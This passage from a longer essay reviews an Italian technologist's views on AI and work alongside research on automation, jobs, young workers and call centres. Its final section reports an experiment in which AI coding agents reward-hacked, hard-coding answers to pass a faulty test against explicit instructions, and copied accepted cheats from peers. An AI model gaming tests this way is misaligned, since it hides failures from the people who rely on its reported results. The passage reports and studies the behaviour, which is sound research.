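Chiriatti's first new proposal about work was a profession, the "Humane AI Architect", which he, Riva and Andrea Gaggioli presented in the Italian edition of *Harvard Business Review* in May 2025. Università Cattolica's *Humane AI Architect* (2025) describes a specialist who would connect technology with human values and know some machine learning, moral philosophy, neuroscience and digital regulation. The *Harvard Business Review* article discusses AI's potential and risks in settings including courts, hospitals, banks and marketing departments. The remedy is still training, but now for the people who shape the system as well as those who must adapt to it. Whether it would work depends on the architect's powers, since one who can only advise may have no effect on, for example, a hiring program the company has already bought.

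Chiriatti was meanwhile selling AI as Lenovo Italia's chief technology and innovation officer. In Start Magazine's *L'era delle macchine pensanti* (2025), he described "Super Agents", programs that coordinate other programs and that, in his words, perceive, decide and act. The earlier essay had denied that a machine's decisions were real decisions. He still said that human intent must guide AI, and he acknowledged that AI's costs could widen inequality. His remedies included investment in skills and Lenovo's own cheaper ways of buying AI.

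Chiriatti made his clearest statement about power in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bandieri 2026), an April interview with Francesca Bandieri for the magazine *DiverCity*. He said that responsibility can't be delegated to a system, because AI is an artefact that people design and use inside organisations. In 2024 he and Riva had warned of a gap in which nobody was fully accountable. The two statements are compatible if the gap is a failure to assign responsibility that people still have. To close it, he wants rules that state who defines the objectives, who selects the data and who decides when an output is acceptable.

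He also said that "who has the authority to disagree" matters more than whether AI is right more often than a person. If an organisation doesn't accept dissent, the system governs decisions instead of supporting them. For example, a recruiter may be allowed to overrule the software that ranks applicants. But if she has to justify every change in writing, and nobody has to justify leaving the ranking alone, she has little authority to disagree and most rankings will stand.

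He then turned to training, and said that a division is emerging between people who can question and interpret AI systems and people who mostly receive the outputs. He said reskilling "cannot be the only solution", because talk of updating skills draws attention to individual workers and away from the employer's choices, such as how to redesign the work and which roles to value.

This adds substantially to the 2019 premise about technology, training and jobs without reversing it. Chiriatti didn't say that training is useless or that past investment failed to bring jobs, and only months earlier he had called for more investment in skills. Two insurance offices could buy the same software and send their clerks on the same 40-hour course. In one, the clerks might then handle disputed claims and be able to overturn the software's decisions, while in the other they might approve 60 of its decisions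 an hour. Because both offices invested equally in technology and training, the premise as Hoepli words it gives no reason to expect a difference. Chiriatti's later view does, and it attributes the difference to a management decision that no course would have entitled the clerks to make.

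## What later evidence says about the book's claims

Since 2019, researchers have published a good deal of evidence on the book's premise that investment in technology and training brings jobs, and on its picture of algorithms that pursue their objectives without regard for people. None of them set out to test the book. They studied particular machines, countries and years, while Chiriatti's claims are general, so their results are relevant to his claims but don't settle them.

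### How automation adds and removes jobs

Three effects decide whether a new technology leaves more jobs or fewer: displacement, the extra demand that lower prices bring, and the creation of new tasks. The earlier example of the office with 60 clerks shows how these effects combine once new tasks are added (all the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Cases a month | Cases per clerk | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
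| Before the software | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Displacement | 6,000 | 150 | 40 |
| Lower prices raise demand | 7,200 | 150 | 48 |
| Six people check the software's decisions | 7,200 | 150 | 54 |

The office loses six jobs overall. If lower prices had brought in 9,000 cases, it would have gained six.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, express displacement as a formula. Suppose machines can do a share θ of an industry's tasks, and that share rises by a small amount Δθ. Before demand responds, the industry's need for labour changes by about

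−Δθ / (1 − θ)

If machines do 20% of the tasks, automating another two percentage points reduces the need for labour by 2.5%. If they already do 80%, the same two points reduce it by 10%, because people do only 20% of the tasks to begin with. The demand effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the workers. A robot that costs only slightly less than workers can displace as many of them as a very cheap one, but it hardly lowers prices, so it creates little new demand.

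Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that estimates like Frey and Osborne's 47% leave out how other industries and occupations respond.

### Robots in American factories

Between 1993 and 2007 the US gained about one industrial robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, which are local labour markets, by how exposed they were to robots. They measured exposure by combining each zone's mix of industries before the robots arrived with how fast robots spread in each of 19 industries. A zone with many car plants was therefore more exposed than one with many hospitals. To exclude problems specific to American industries, they used the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the US in adopting them. They also checked that the exposed zones hadn't already been following different trends between 1970 and 1990.

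Within a zone, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. People elsewhere gained from cheaper goods. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the same increase in robots lowered the national share in work by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42%. The fall in employment is equivalent to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot or, according to MIT Sloan, some 400,000 in all. The national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they need extra assumptions about trade between zones.

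This is a clear case of investment in technology reducing employment, so technology alone doesn't always bring jobs. Chiriatti's premise also includes training, but the estimates don't separate places that trained people from those that didn't, so they can't show whether more training would have helped. They do count against treating "technology" as one thing, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses from other information technology or from capital investment in general.

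### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

Research on new tasks gives the best support for the hopeful side of the premise. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on its forms. They kept the titles that seemed to describe new kinds of work, such as fingernail technician (added in 2000) and cybersecurity analyst (2018). They left out rewordings, such as "software applications developer" when the index already had "software developer".

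Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count the people under each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, Autor and colleagues assumed that 30% of its workers held them. The Bureau's index also keeps titles that may have died out, so it can't be used to measure how much work has disappeared since 1940.

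Autor and colleagues then matched the text of US patents to occupations. They distinguished inventions that resemble what workers do, such as a machine that sorts post, from inventions that resemble what an occupation produces, such as a method for strengthening fingernails. The first kind may replace workers, and the second may make their output more valuable. Inventions that improved output led to new job titles and more employment. Those that automated tasks produced no new titles and reduced employment. The employment losses seem to have grown since 1980, while the gains have not.

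The history that Chiriatti relies on is therefore partly right, since new work did appear on a very large scale. But not every technology created it, and it didn't necessarily go to the people who had lost work. Before 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a degree, in low-paid services. A follow-up by Autor, Chin and colleagues, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), found that younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate share of it. New work also pays more at first, but according to the Stone Center's summary of the same research, *What makes new work different from more work* (2026), that advantage shrinks as more people acquire the skills.

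### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is harder to assess because the evidence covers only a few years. The most discussed American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first appeared in August 2025. In its latest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over or speed up.

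They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

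The shortfall comes from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before, so a count of dismissals would miss most of those affected, who were never hired. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, halving this relative fall to 9 points.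 Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Either something else hurt graduate occupations, or AI affects them because it can do what graduates learn.

### Why Denmark gives a different answer

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) update a Danish study from 2025. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. In the 2024 round, they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users, and did the same for workplaces.

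The average effect on both was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. But about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% where employers did not. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupations, and the earnings of those who did grew faster, though they were too few to affect the average.

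Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark as in the US. But firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on young workers more than firms that didn't. The two studies therefore differ mainly on whether AI caused the decline.

An invented case shows how both results can be correct. Two marketing agencies used to hire ten juniors a year each. One adopts AI and hires eight. The other also hires only eight, because it expects to adopt AI soon or has to match its rival's lower prices. Nearby hospitals hire as many nurses as before. Comparing marketing with nursing shows a 20% fall. Comparing the two agencies shows no effect, because comparisons between firms can miss effects that spread beyond those that adopt AI. Both comparisons would give the same results if AI had played no part and clients had cut their advertising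 budgets, so a comparison between occupations can attribute to AI a fall that has another cause.

The Danish records also stop 18 months before the American ones, and AI improved a lot in that time. The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours in their first two years, but weak evidence about their effects in 2026. The American gap is still growing, which makes it harder to dismiss as a lingering effect of the pandemic, but its cause remains uncertain.

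### Call centres and the question of training

Customer service was expected to be one of the first occupations lost to automation. An October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the other 62 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

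The Philippines, however, added about 60,000 workers in contact centres and other business-process services in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan notes that growth doesn't rule out displacement, because firms can cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more people without AI. Employment can also fall worldwide while rising in one country if AI makes it easier to move work there. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier.

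What happens to workers who leave call centres matters for the other half of Chiriatti's premise. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into the growing fields of technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

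These figures don't show whether training would have helped, because they don't compare people who took a course with similar people who didn't. If 60 out of 100 former call-centre workers have a job a year after a course, but so do 55 out of 100 similar people who didn't take it, the course accounts for five of the 60 jobs. Punongbayan asks what workers are supposed to "upskill" into, and wants governments to judge publicly funded training by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more.

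The Danish study's evidence on training covers people who already had jobs. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff to use them, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet these workplaces didn't hire more people or pay more in total. After two years, this combination, which is close to the one recommended in the premise, had brought neither job losses nor job gains.

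In the American results, firms in exposed occupations hire fewer people aged 22 to 25, although this group has usually finished its education more recently than anyone else at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge people learn from textbooks and complement knowledge they gain through practice. If so, another course may help young people less than a first job would. Punongbayan therefore calls for paid apprenticeships in which AI does the simple tasks that beginners used to learn on.

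### Passing the test without solving the problem

The word "selfish" in the book's subtitle raises a different issue, which is that a system can meet its objective and still defeat the purpose behind it. Suppose a call centre sets its software to keep calls short. The software meets its target by cutting the average call from six minutes to four, but 60 of every 100 customers have to ring back, so those 100 customers spend a total of 640 minutes on the phone instead of 600.

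Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this problem in AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task using tools such as a file editor. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on one OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, as if it required 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returned 5 for that sum. The agents had instructions not to cheat, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

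Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected code cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

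This supports one part of the "selfish algorithm" picture. Software can pursue a score in ways its instructions explicitly forbid, and the behaviour can spread. The method somewhat resembled Dawkins's replicators, since agents copied it from one another, and did so more often when the record marked it as accepted. But the behaviour didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

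The experiments don't show self-interest, however, and Vaid didn't test for it. The models' internal settings stayed fixed, so passing a test didn't alter the models or produce more copies of them. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. One sentence saying that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat with no example to copy. It's also possible that agents just learned a working method from the record.

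The results do not apply to all AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No customer depended on the programs, so the experiments did not test for harm to people.

Chiriatti's later claim that people set the goals of such systems fits these results only in part. The written rule required honest code, but the acceptance label rewarded any code that passed, and most agents followed the label. People were responsible for both the rule and the label. Vaid suggests that developers label work as accepted only after it passes further tests that the agents can't see, but didn't try this in the experiments. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
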